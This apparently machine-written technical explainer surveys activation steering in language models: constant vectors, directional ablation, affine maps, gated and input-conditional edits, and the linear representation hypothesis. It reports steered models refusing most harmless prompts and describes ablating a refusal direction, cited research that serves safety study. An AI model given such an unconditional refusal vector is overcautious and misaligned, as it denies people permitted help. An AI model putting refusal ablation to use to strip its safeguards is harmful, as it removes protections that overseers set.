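# Fixed and Input-Conditional Interventions on Language Model Activations, and What Each Assumes About Representation

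## Activations, concept directions and steering vectors

Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour by editing the numbers the model computes while it runs. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the text so far. Its developers usually change its behaviour by training it further, which changes its learned weights, or by rewording its instructions. Steering changes neither the weights nor the instructions. Researchers have used it to make models more or less sycophantic, to turn hostile continuations into friendly ones, and to induce or suppress refusals. The simplest interventions add the same vector on every input. Others first infer the kind of input from the model's internal state and adjust the edit accordingly. Both assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of a model's internal states, but they differ in how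 constant that direction must be across contexts.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and converts each token into a list of numbers called its embedding. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which transforms each token's list separately. Every block computes an update from the current list and adds it to that list, so the list at any depth is the original embedding plus all the updates so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this running sum as a residual stream that connects the layers. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's list into a probability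 for each possible next token.

The activation, or hidden state, written h, is this list for one token at one layer. In GPT-2 XL, an early model used in much steering research, it contains 1,600 numbers, which we can treat as the coordinates of a point in 1,600-dimensional space. A 20-token prompt passing through the model's 48 layers produces 960 of these points, and anyone reading or editing activations has to choose among them.

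Layers only add to the residual stream, so a steering vector inserted at one layer remains in the stream at later layers unless one of them cancels it. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the stream's whole vector space, along with the weights that interact with it, would not change the model's output. Individual coordinates therefore need not have meanings of their own, so researchers look for concepts along directions that combine many coordinates.

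### The linear representation hypothesis

The idea that directions carry meaning is older than the transformer. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) used networks that assign one vector to each word. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a point whose nearest word is "queen", so the step from man to woman is roughly the same as the step from king to queen. The arithmetic is less exact than its fame suggests, because the search for the nearest word leaves out the words in the question. In a comparison on nearly 20,000 such analogies, the best all-round architecture correctly answered 55% of the questions about meaning and 59% of those about grammar.

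Under the linear representation hypothesis, a neural network represents a concept as a direction in its activation space. How far an activation lies along the direction indicates how strongly the concept is present, and pushing the activation along it makes the concept more present. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong form, in which all the features a network uses are linear directions, from a weak form, in which some are. The strong form has counterexamples, such as the circle in which language models arrange the days of the week. The weak form is nearly impossible to refute, so they question whether it should be called a hypothesis. A claim becomes testable once it specifies the model, the layer, the concept and the data. Adding the same vector to the activations for every input also assumes that the direction keeps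 its meaning and effect whatever else the input contains.

### Finding a direction

Suppose activations had only two coordinates, and a model produced (3, 1) and (5, 3) on two true statements and (1, 1) and (3, 3) on two false ones.

The difference in means is the average activation on examples with a property minus the average on examples without it. Here the activations average (4, 2) on true statements and (2, 2) on false ones, so the difference is (2, 0) and the direction for truth points along the first coordinate.

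A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, trained to read a property from activations. A linear probe multiplies each coordinate by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Weights of (1, −1) give both true statements a score of 2 and both false ones a score of 0, so a threshold of 1 classifies all four correctly. The difference in means points along the first coordinate, where the true statements lie at 3 and 5 and the false ones at 1 and 3. It is a worse classifier because no threshold can separate the two statements at 3.

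The two methods disagree because a second feature, such as the statement's topic, moves activations along (1, 1) in both groups, which is not perpendicular to the truth direction. The probe's direction tilts away from the truth direction to cancel this interference. Marks and Tegmark (2023) use a similar arrangement in *The Geometry of Truth* to show how logistic regression, the usual way of training a linear probe, can miss the direction along which a model represents truth.

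The tilt makes the probe's direction better for detection but worse for intervention. Adding (2, 0) to the false statements moves them to (3, 1) and (5, 3), where the true ones were. Adding the probe's direction, (1, −1), is the same as adding (2, 0) and subtracting (1, 1), so it changes the topic as well as the truth value.

Directions from real models often disagree less than those in the toy example, which have a cosine similarity of 0.71. Cosine similarity measures the angle between two vectors and is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports an average similarity across layers of 0.98 or higher for compassion in two models. For honesty, the average was 0.94 in a Llama model and 0.80 in a Qwen model, where the honest and dishonest examples overlapped more.

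Marks and Tegmark found that difference-in-means probes classified about as accurately as logistic regression but found directions with more causal influence on the model's output. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, built a series of directions that moved gradually from a classifier-like direction to the difference in means. For truthfulness and sentiment in three models, the direction that detected the concept best was never the one that steered best, and steering worked better with directions closer to the difference in means.

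### Adding a vector

A steering vector, v, is a vector that one adds to an activation to make a behaviour or concept more or less likely. The edit is

h′ = h + αv

where the steering strength, α, sets how far the activation moves. With v = (2, 0) and α = 1, the activation (1, 1) becomes (3, 1). A negative α pushes the other way. With α = 3 the result is (7, 1), farther out than any activation in the example, and in a real model the later layers would then have to work from a state unlike those that ordinary text produces.

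In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) obtained usable steering vectors, each from a single pair of prompts. Their method, activation addition, runs the model on two prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", records the activations at one layer, and subtracts the second set from the first. It then scales the difference and adds it to the model's activations as the model processes a new prompt. With the "Love" minus "Hate" vector, GPT-2 XL continued "I hate you because" with a declaration of affection. When a wedding vector was added at the best layer, over 90% of completions mentioned weddings, compared with about 2% without it.

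One pair of prompts differs in many ways besides the intended one. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, reduced this noise by averaging over hundreds of pairs. Each pair repeats one multiple-choice question and changes only the final answer letter, so that most of the shared content cancels:

v = average over pairs of [h(question, answer showing the behaviour) − h(question, opposite answer)]

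The steering vector is a difference in means over matched examples, and the method adds it at every token position after the user's prompt. One test measured corrigibility, meaning willingness to accept modification, with questions such as whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, the average probability of the corrigible answer was 0.57 without steering, 0.83 with the vector added and 0.45 with it subtracted. For sycophancy, adding the vector at the same strength should have raised the score, but the score fell slightly, from 0.63 without steering to 0.60.

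Steering success also depends heavily on which activations are averaged. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (Ye, Ran and colleagues, 2026) varied this choice across three models and kept the rest of the procedure fixed. Vectors from the last token of a prompt requesting a behaviour succeeded 48% of the time on average, compared with 20% for vectors averaged over answers that already displayed the behaviour.

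### Removing a direction

Directional ablation removes an activation's component along one direction. If v̂ is the steering vector rescaled to length 1, the dot product h·v̂ measures how far h extends along it, and the edit subtracts that amount:

h′ = h − (h·v̂)v̂

In the toy example v̂ is (1, 0), so (5, 3) becomes (0, 3) and (1, 1) becomes (0, 1). The true and false statements both end up at (0, 1) and (0, 3), so their positions no longer distinguish them.

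Arditi and colleagues introduced the method in 2024 in their work on refusal. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) describes the steps: computing a difference in means at each layer, selecting one, rescaling it, and removing its component at every token position and layer. Removing the component at a single layer would not be enough, because later layers can write it back.

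Adding a direction tests whether it is sufficient to produce a behaviour, while ablating it tests whether the behaviour depends on it. Ablation needs a control because any edit might disturb the model. In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), ablating a direction associated with derailed answers cut their number from 21 in 50 to 9 on one half of the items and from 23 to 5 on the other. Ablating a random direction changed the wording of more than 40 answers in each half but preserved the behaviour. Results for sentiment are similar. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023), ablating one direction eliminated 76% of above-chance accuracy on a standard sentiment test. In *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026), ablation reduced accuracy by 5 to 37 percentage points across three models, while ablating random directions reduced it by less than 1 point.

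### Measuring effect and damage

An evaluation of steering has to measure both the change in the target behaviour and the harm to the rest of the model's behaviour. To measure the change, experimenters record the probability of the answer that shows the target behaviour, count refusals, or have a second model rate the steered text.

Perplexity is a common measure of the second. It expresses how poorly a model predicts a text:

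perplexity = exp(−average log-probability of each actual next token)

A model that gives every actual next token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing evenly among four candidates. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Experimenters can measure a steered model's perplexity on human writing. Turner and colleagues found that their wedding vector improved prediction of sentences about weddings and preserved it on unrelated ones. Experimenters can also use a separate model's perplexity on the steered text to judge its fluency. In the same study's toxicity test, steering OPT, an older model, lowered average toxicity from 0.134 to 0.112 but raised the disfluency score from 8.9 to 13.8. Low perplexity doesn't rule out every kind of damage, since text that repeats one phrase over and over is easy to predict.

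Panickssery and colleagues used MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, to test whether a model keeps its knowledge when steered. They drew ten questions from each subject, reduced each question to two options and measured the probability the model gave to the correct one. The unsteered model scored 0.63 and the steered versions scored between 0.57 and 0.65, which they judged no significant effect. But guessing between two options yields about 0.5, so subtracting the hallucination vector, which lowered the score to 0.57, removed nearly half of the model's margin over chance.

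The effect of steering and the damage it does both tend to grow with the strength α. Panickssery and colleagues limited their range of strengths because larger ones degraded the text. A measurement at a single strength is therefore weak evidence about a method. Using the same α for two methods does not make the comparison fair, because their vectors can differ in length. It is better to vary the strength, plot effect against damage, and compare the curves. A method is better where it achieves more of the target behaviour at the same damage.

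Sadeghi and Becker compared the steering effects of their directions at one such level of damage, measured by how much each intervention shifted next-token predictions on neutral sentences. They caution that interventions that disturb neutral text equally may disturb a particular task by different amounts.

How well a vector steers also depends on the layer. Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, searched over layers and strengths together. Steering worked across a wide range of settings for some concepts but only a narrow range for others, so a poor result at a default setting may be due to the setting rather than the vector.

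### When a refusal vector meets a harmless question

The usefulness of a trade-off curve depends on how damage is measured. In *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024) built a vector that induces refusal and added it on every prompt in seven chat models. They tested each model on 450 harmful prompts and 500 harmless ones. The table shows the percentage of prompts each model refused before and after steering.

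| Model | Harmful, before | Harmful, after | Harmless, before | Harmless, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 1.8B | 45.8 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 96.4 |
| Danube 3 | 46.2 | 77.1 | 0.6 | 46.0 |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1 | 93.3 | 5.2 | 89.6 |
| Zephyr Beta | 35.8 | 99.3 | 0.2 | 94.8 |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3 | 98.0 | 1.0 | 91.8 |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | 80.7 | 84.4 | 3.0 | 80.6 |
| NeuralDaredevil | 25.8 | 99.1 | 2.4 | 98.6 |

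When asked to name two countries that use the euro, the smallest model replied that it was unable to help. Perplexity is a poor way to detect such a failure, because a polite refusal is fluent English. Experimenters can detect it by also running control inputs, whose answers the intervention should not change, and counting how many answers do change. To address this problem, Lee and colleagues proposed conditional activation steering, which applies the vector only when the prompt's activations match a chosen condition. Qwen 1.5 32B already refused four in five harmful prompts. Applying the vector without a condition raised that rate by less than 4 percentage points, but raised the refusal rate for harmless prompts by almost 78 points.

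## What makes an intervention fixed or input-conditional

The method that Lee and colleagues proposed for harmless questions keeps the refusal vector as it is and changes only when to add it. Other methods vary the size of the edit from one activation to the next, or compute a new direction each time. To compare them, write down the change an intervention makes,

Δ(h) = h′ − h

and look at how that change depends on the activation h.

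### Four forms of change

| Intervention | Change Δ(h) | What varies with the activation |
|---|---|---|
| Constant vector | αv | Nothing |
| Fixed map | (A − I)h + b | Size and sign, sometimes direction, under one affine rule |
| Gated vector | g(h)αv | Size, between zero and αv |
| Input-dependent direction | αd(h) | Direction, and usually size |

A fixed map replaces h with Ah + b, where the matrix A and the vector b are the same for every input and I is the matrix that leaves a vector unchanged. Directional ablation is the case with A = I − v̂v̂ᵀ and b = 0. It removes the concept only if a component of zero means that the concept is absent. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, reject that assumption, because typical activations lie far from zero and the typical level of a behaviour is rarely none. Their affine edit uses a different reference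 point:

h′ = h − proj(h) + proj(r⁻) + αr

Here r is the difference in means, r⁻ is the average activation on examples without the behaviour, and proj gives a vector's component along r. Setting α = 0 moves the activation's component along r to its average without the behaviour, and setting α = 1 moves it to its average with the behaviour, whatever its original value.

Some fixed maps treat each coordinate separately, multiplying it by a weight and adding an offset. *HyperTransport* (2026) notes that when every weight is 1, such a map just adds a constant vector. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) multiplies selected coordinates by preset factors. This is also a fixed map, since the factors do not depend on the input, though the paper calls it adaptive because a larger activation receives a larger change.

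A gated vector multiplies a constant vector by a gate. Lee and colleagues' gate returns 0 or 1. The gate that Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, proposed returns any value between them and works with any steering map T:

h′ = (1 − g(h))h + g(h)T(h)

If T adds αv, the change is g(h)αv.

K-Steer, a baseline in *Policy Gradient Steering* (2026), steers in a direction that depends on the input. It trains a nonlinear classifier on activations and moves each activation in the direction that most reduces the classifier's loss at that point. The direction varies because the classifier is nonlinear. With logistic regression, the update would be α(1 − p)w, where w is the classifier's weight vector and p is the probability of the desired class. This is a gated vector, since its direction is fixed and only its size depends on the input.

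The categories overlap in one case, where a single matrix moves different activations in different directions, as ablating several directions at once does. The simplest convention is to count these rules as fixed maps and reserve the last category for rules that no single matrix and offset can express.

### A toxic input and a benign one

Suppose activations have two coordinates, the first of which measures toxicity. A toxic input lies at (3, 1) and a benign one at (−1, 2). Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues would call the toxic input a source input, because it shows the unwanted behaviour, and the benign one a control input, because steering should leave it alone. Target inputs show the wanted behaviour. The same examples can serve as target and control when the target is as broad as safe text in general, but not when it is as narrow as a set of refusal phrases.

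| Intervention | Toxic input, from (3, 1) | Benign input, from (−1, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Add (−2, 0) | (1, 1) | (−3, 2) |
| Ablate the toxicity coordinate | (0, 1) | (0, 2) |
| Set the toxicity coordinate to −1 | (−1, 1) | (−1, 2) |
| Cap the toxicity coordinate at 0 | (0, 1) | (−1, 2) |
| Add (−2, 0) only if toxicity exceeds 1 | (1, 1) | (−1, 2) |
| Move back 2 units along a curve | (1, −1) | (−3, 4) |

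Adding the vector moves both inputs by the same amount, so the benign one ends up farther from toxicity than it needed to be. Ablation moves the benign input toward toxicity, from −1 to 0. The affine edit to −1 leaves it unchanged, but only because this input is already at the reference value. The same edit would move another benign input, at (−2, 2), up to −1.

Capping limits the component along v̂ to a threshold τ:

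h′ = h − max(0, h·v̂ − τ)v̂

A cap amounts to a gated affine edit that sets the activation's component along a direction to τ whenever it exceeds τ. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) instead uses a floor to keep models near their default assistant persona. It raises the component along the persona direction whenever that component falls below the 25th percentile of previously observed values. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (Meek, Cox and colleagues, 2026) applies both caps and floors to reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored.

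A cap and a thresholded vector treat the benign input identically but behave differently near their thresholds. The thresholded vector changes a toxicity of 1.1 to −0.9 and leaves 0.9 unchanged, so two nearly equal values end up far apart and in reverse order. The cap reduces both values to 0.

The last row follows *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), which steers image generators along a learned curve γ. An encoder finds the activation's position z on the curve, and the method adds γ(z + α) − γ(z). In the table, the curve is (z, z²/4), z is the toxicity coordinate and α is −2, so the toxic input moves by (−2, −2) and the benign one by (−2, 2). If the curve were a straight line, both would move by the same vector. Here the direction depends on the input, but the benign input moves as far as the toxic one, so computing a direction from the input does not by itself make an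 intervention selective.

### What a condition can govern

An intervention has several settings, and a condition can control any of them. For one token at one layer, the change has the general form

Δ = s(m ⊙ d)

where s is the strength, d is the direction, m is a list of zeros and ones that selects coordinates, and ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. Each can depend on the input, the layer and the token.

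Lee and colleagues use a condition on the input to decide whether to steer, setting the strength s to either zero or a preset value. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues also use the input to decide how strongly to steer. In K-Steer and the curved-path methods, the direction d depends on the input.

The choice of layer is usually the same for every input. *Where to Steer* (Gadgil, Lin and Lee, 2026) tested this convention on 13 sets of multiple-choice questions about model behaviour. It measured steerability, the rate at which a model's preference for the desired answer rises with α. Choosing the best layer separately for each question raised steerability by an average of 55% in a Llama 2 model and 86% in a Qwen 1.5 model. Each question's best layer was on average 3.8 layers from the best single layer in Llama and 6.5 in Qwen. These gains are an upper limit, because each question's best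 layer was found by trying them all, and the maximum of 32 or 40 noisy scores is high partly by luck. The paper's practical method instead trains a small network to predict the layer from the prompt. Adding a constant vector at the predicted layer is equivalent to having a gated vector at every layer and opening exactly one gate.

The choice of which tokens to steer can also be fixed or depend on the input. If the gate is computed separately for each token, the intervention can change the activations at a hostile phrase without steering the rest of the sentence.

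A condition can also select coordinates, which Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026), in *GAPS*, call neurons. They use two masks:

h′ = h + αg(h)(m₁ ⊙ m₂(h)) ⊙ v

The mask m₁ keeps the neurons whose values reliably separate examples of the unwanted concept from others. It is the same for every input, so by itself it only replaces v with a sparser constant vector. The mask m₂ keeps a neuron only while its current value is more typical of the unwanted concept than of the wanted one. With Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues' gate, the best setting within a fixed limit on capability loss lowered a Gemma 3 model's share of toxic continuations from 6.52% to 3.52%. Adding both masks lowered it to 0.48%.

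Selecting neurons based on the input also changes the direction of the intervention. If v is (−2, −1), masking the second coordinate turns it into (−2, 0). Because of m₂, the method of Fereidouni and colleagues belongs with the interventions whose direction depends on the input, although they present it as an extension of gating.

### When to decide, and from what

Lee and colleagues check their condition once, while the model processes the prompt. If the prompt meets it, they add the vector at every later step. The change to a given token then depends on an earlier activation and not on the one under edit:

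Δ(hₜ) = g(h at the prompt)αv

The gate in this method is set once per prompt, so the same vector is either added throughout the response or not added. Fereidouni and colleagues describe the same method with a gate that depends on the current activation and is recomputed at each generated token. The same name therefore covers two interventions that can act differently on the same conversation.

How often an intervention checks its condition matters most in long conversations. *The Assistant Axis* found that the content of a user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in how close the model's next response was to the assistant persona. A condition checked only on the opening message could therefore be out of date a few turns later. The paper applies its floor at every token and at several layers at once.

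Meek and colleagues' review of steering methods includes an intermediate case, a feedback controller that resets the steering strength for each chunk of text according to earlier measurements. They classify methods by how closely the edit depends on the current activation. By that standard, conditional activation steering belongs with constant vectors, because its vector stays the same once it is switched on, and directional ablation is more input-dependent than either. Sorting methods by whether they can skip some inputs would reverse that order.

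The decision to intervene can be made by a gate that uses the model's activations or by an outside classifier that uses the text. Gadgil and colleagues' method is of the second kind and can pass the prompt through a separate text encoder. Both decisions ultimately depend on the text, since the model computes its activations from it, but they differ in practice. An outside classifier can decide before the model runs, and steering cannot change how it classifies the prompt. A gate at a later layer receives activations that steering at earlier layers has already changed. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues fit their gates on unsteered activations and rely on this feedback. If earlier edits have moved an activation away from the unwanted behaviour, the next gate returns a lower value.

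### Ablation as a single rule with unequal changes

Directional ablation uses the same formula for every input, but the change it makes, −(h·v̂)v̂, varies with the activation h. In the example, the change is −3 units of toxicity for one input and +1 for the other. Meek and colleagues call this self-gating because the activation's component along v̂ sets the size of the edit.

Unlike a gate, which runs from 0 to 1 and so can weaken a push but not reverse it, ablation reverses its push when the component changes sign. It leaves an activation unchanged only when the component is exactly zero. This matters if negative values are meaningful, as Vu and Nguyen (2025) found for refusal in *Angular Steering*. Activations on harmful and harmless prompts lay on opposite sides of zero along the refusal direction.

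Another method rotates activations within a fixed plane. This is a fixed intervention if it turns every activation by the same angle, since one matrix can do that, but it is input-conditional if it turns every activation to the same final angle, because the amount of turning then depends on the starting angle. An adaptive version rotates only activations with a positive component along the refusal direction. In the two smallest models tested, rotating every activation often produced incoherent text, while the adaptive version kept perplexity closer to that of the unsteered model.

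### A gate as a fixed function

A gate is also fixed once it is trained. The gate in Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues' work applies an S-shaped function to a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates, with the same weights for every input. The whole intervention is therefore one fixed function from h to h′, as ablation is.

A fixed map can act as a gate without using a threshold. *AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) adds Dh to the activation h, where D is a matrix learned so that Dh is almost zero on benign prompts and close to a refusal vector on malicious ones. *PatchBench* (2026) accurately describes this as a prompt-dependent steering vector, but the same matrix produces the vector for every prompt.

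In the two-coordinate example, the matrix that does this gives

Δ(x, y) = ((2x + y)/7)(−2, 0)

For the toxic input the fraction is (6 + 1)/7 = 1, and for the benign input it is (−2 + 2)/7 = 0. The results are (1, 1) and (−1, 2), the same as with the thresholded vector. The two methods differ on a second benign input, at (−3, 1). The thresholded vector leaves it unchanged, but the matrix gives a fraction of −5/7 and moves it about 1.4 units toward toxicity. With two coordinates, a matrix that still steers can leave at most one line through the origin unchanged. Real models have thousands of coordinates, so a matrix can leave more directions unchanged, but the method still needs malicious prompts to differ from benign ones along directions in which benign activations have almost no component.

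### The same vector with different effects

The definition of a constant vector covers only the layer where the edit takes place. If F stands for all the later layers, the effect on the output is

F(h + αv) − F(h)

This is the same for every h only if F is affine, and the later layers of a transformer are not.

Normalisation is one reason that adding the same vector can affect activations differently. Many current models rescale each activation to a standard length before every attention and feed-forward block, so its direction matters more than its size. Adding (−2, 0) to (3, 1) gives (1, 1), which turns the activation by about 27 degrees. Adding it to (6, 2), which has the same direction and twice the length, gives (4, 2), which turns the activation by only about 8 degrees.

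Attention is another. To decide how much to draw from each earlier token, an attention block compares a query vector from the current token with a key vector from each earlier one. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, analysed what happens when one adds a constant vector r to the queries. With steering strength λ and keys of dimension d′, the score of token j relative to token k shifts by

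λ r·(keyⱼ − keyₖ)/√d′

The keys come from the text, so the same r redirects attention differently in every context. Equal shifts in score can also change attention by different amounts. With two tokens, raising one token's score by 1 lifts its share of attention from 50% to 73%, but from 95% only to 98%. Luo and colleagues also removed the parts of r that redirect attention. Removing directions that accounted for as little as 20% of the variation among keys eliminated most of the steering effect, so in these experiments most of the effect depended on context.

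Behaviour can also have thresholds. In an example from Marshall and colleagues, adding a refusal vector made a Llama 3 model refuse a harmless question about changing careers. The model already refused a request for a botnet, so the vector made no such difference there. A constant vector can thus produce conditional behaviour, so conditional behaviour does not show that the intervention was conditional.

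### Classes of function

Every method described so far is a fixed function of something the model has read, but the methods differ in which functions they allow. One practical test is whether an edit can be made by changing an existing layer's weights, which requires the edit to be affine. *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible* (2024) points out that both addition and ablation pass this test. If a layer writes Wx + c into the residual stream, addition changes c to c + αv, and ablation multiplies both W and c by I − v̂v̂ᵀ. A cap is not affine, so no new values of W and c can produce it. An extra neuron that outputs max(0, h·v̂ − τ) could, and its weights would be as permanent as any others.

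The class of function determines which activations an intervention can leave unchanged. Adding a nonzero constant vector changes every activation. An affine map that leaves two activations unchanged does the same to every point on the line through them, including any toxic activation there. A gate that compares one weighted sum with a threshold leaves everything on one side of a boundary unchanged, so it can preserve benign activations while changing their mirror images. However, it cannot steer a toxic activation that lies between two benign ones it preserves. Steering that activation requires a nonlinear gate or a more general input-dependent rule.

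More flexible classes of intervention have more parameters to estimate from the same examples. For activations with 4,096 coordinates, a constant vector has 4,096 parameters, a logistic gate adds 4,097, and an unrestricted matrix has about 16.8 million. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues warn that AlphaSteer's matrix is prone to overfitting when data are scarce. Sheng and colleagues restrict the matrix to directions along which benign activations have almost no component, and penalise large entries. This reduces the effective number of parameters, but the result still depends on how well the benign sample covers the inputs the model will later receive.

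## What a constant vector assumes

A constant vector has fewer parameters than a gated vector or a matrix, but its use requires more assumptions about the model. Anyone who computes v from a sample and then adds αv to every activation needs five things to be true:

1. The concept has one direction.
2. The direction is the same in every context.
3. Every input needs the same displacement.
4. Later layers respond to that displacement alike.
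5. Every input needs changing at all.

An assumption can fail even when the ones before it hold. For example, a concept might have the same direction in every context, but some inputs might need a much larger shift than others.

### One direction per concept

The circle of weekdays is the best-known exception. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) reports it in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, with the days in calendar order. A two-dimensional pattern could also be two unrelated features that share a plane. To rule this out, Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if rotating and shifting its coordinates splits it into two parts that either vary independently, like latitude and longitude, or never occur together, like breeds of dog. Among 1,000 clusters of GPT-2 features, the weekday circle ranked ninth on a score for resisting both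 splits.

Mistral also uses its circle. It correctly answered 31 of 49 questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" Engels and colleagues then replaced the model's position on the circle with another day's position and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation.

If the days of the week are evenly spaced on a circle, no constant vector can move every day to the next one. Suppose the circle has radius 1 and Monday is at (1, 0). The step from Monday to Tuesday is (−0.38, 0.78). Adding this step to Friday, at (−0.90, −0.43), gives (−1.28, 0.35), which is closest in angle to Thursday, so the vector that moves Monday forward moves Friday back. Averaging over all the days does not help, because the seven steps sum to zero and the difference in means is therefore zero.

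Engels and colleagues agree with critics that the circle is still linear in a broader sense, since it lies in a plane. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) likewise argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that a linear feature need not be one-dimensional. The linear representation hypothesis survives under this broader definition, but a constant vector can still only move activations along a line. A fixed map can still work, since one matrix that rotates the plane by a seventh of a turn advances every day correctly. A circular feature is therefore a reason to reject constant vectors, but it does not by itself justify inferring what kind of input is present.

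Circles may also be rare. Engels and colleagues found few other interpretable features with more than one dimension, and could not tell whether few exist or their method had missed them. Many of the behaviours that people steer, such as refusal or positive sentiment, have two opposite poles, but some concepts have no natural opposite. Park et al., in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, give the example of whether a text is about an animal. They represent sets of categories as polytopes, which are shapes with corners and flat sides, such as triangles. If mammals, birds and fish are the corners of a triangle, the direction from mammals to birds differs from the direction from fish to birds.

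The first assumption also does not require the direction to be unique, since steering needs only one that works. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, computed vectors for the same behaviours from seven types of prompt. The vectors pointed in different directions but performed about equally well. Success with one vector therefore does not show that the model has a single direction for the concept.

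A probe provides weaker support than it may seem to. Yao and colleagues point out that a steering vector is a displacement and a probe is a rule for measuring activations, though computers store both as lists of numbers. Suppose we doubled the first coordinate of every activation and adjusted the later weights to keep the model's output the same. The displacement (2, 0) would become (4, 0), while the probe weights (1, −1) would become (0.5, −1). Because the two lists transform differently, finding one is not the same as finding the other. In their survey of the hypothesis, Lee and colleagues draw a related distinction between whether a model represents a feature linearly and whether its later computation uses that representation.

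### The same direction in every context

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, give a formal definition of an intervention direction. They write λ(x) for the vector a model computes from a text x just before it predicts the next word, and γ(y) for the vector it stores for each possible next word y. The prediction is

P(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x)·γ(y))

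A concept W is a binary factor with values 0 and 1, such as gender (male or female). Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary without the other. Gender and language are separable, for example, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover every combination of the two.

The vector λ̄ is the direction for W if

λ₁ − λ₀ = aλ̄ for some a > 0

for any context vectors λ₀ and λ₁ that satisfy two conditions:

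P(W = 1 | λ₁) > P(W = 1 | λ₀)

P(W, Z | λ₁) / P(W, Z | λ₀) = P(W | λ₁) / P(W | λ₀) for every Z causally separable from W

The first condition means that W = 1 is more likely in the second context. The second condition means that the two contexts differ in W but not in any separable concept. Park and colleagues give the example of two sentences that begin "He is the monarch of England" and "She is the monarch of England".

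The word "any" makes the direction independent of context, so a single λ̄ has to fit sentences about monarchs, recipes and court cases. The number a can differ between pairs of contexts. The definition therefore fixes the direction of the displacement but not its length, which means it includes the first two assumptions but not the third.

Park and colleagues prove that adding more of λ̄ makes W = 1 more likely and leaves the probabilities of separable concepts unchanged. They tested this on a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters. When they added the male-to-female vector after "Long live the", the most likely next word changed from "king" to "queen", and at higher strengths "king" dropped out of the top five. Across their test prompts, the vector did not change the odds of "King" relative to "king", which differ only in capitalisation.

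This experiment tests the claim about "any" pair of prompts only indirectly, because pairs that satisfy both conditions are hard to find. Park and colleagues computed the direction from pairs of words such as "king" and "queen", using a theorem that connects word pairs to prompt pairs. The word pairs shared a direction for 26 of 27 concepts, all except the relation between a thing and its parts.

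They also found that separable concepts were nearly perpendicular under their chosen measure of angle, as their theory predicts. The LessWrong post *intricacies of feature geometry in large language models* objects that this pattern appears almost everywhere, even where it should not. Lee and colleagues add that random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. The test with "king" and "queen" is stronger evidence because it measures the vector's effect.

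The direction for a feature can depend on context even when the representation is linear. Lee and colleagues describe an example from an experiment by Nanda and colleagues on a model trained to predict Othello moves. Linear probes were 99% accurate at distinguishing the current player's pieces from the opponent's, but only 62% to 75% accurate at distinguishing black pieces from white ones. Because the players alternate, a vector that turns a piece into the current player's makes it black on one move and white on the next.

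The model represents "mine" with a constant direction, so a defender of the second assumption can say that "black" was the wrong concept. But this helps with steering only if the experimenter has discovered which variable matters. Anyone who wants a black piece must still work out whose turn it is and choose the sign of the vector accordingly.

### The same displacement for every input

Even if a direction is the same in every context, it does not determine how far each input should move. Yao and colleagues observe that Arditi and colleagues both added and ablated their refusal vector. The effect of addition depends on the vector's length, whereas ablation depends only on the line it lies along, so successful ablation is evidence that inputs share a line but not that they should all move the same distance along it.

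Moving every input by the same amount is exactly right when the target activations have the same distribution as the source activations, shifted to a different place. Let m₁ and m₂ be the source and target means, and let D be the displacement that some map gives to an activation. If the map turns the source distribution into the target distribution, the average of D must be m₂ − m₁. Its average squared length is then

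E‖D‖² = ‖m₂ − m₁‖² + E‖D − (m₂ − m₁)‖²

The last term is zero only if every activation moves by m₂ − m₁. So if this translation produces the target distribution, it does so with the least possible movement and is the optimal transport map. The distributions can have any shape if they differ only in position. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* interprets difference-in-means steering as an optimal transport map of this kind.

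Gaussian distributions show what happens when the shapes differ. A Gaussian is a bell-shaped distribution that depends only on its mean and its covariance Σ, a matrix that describes how the coordinates spread and vary together. The optimal map from one Gaussian to another is

T(h) = m₂ + A(h − m₁)

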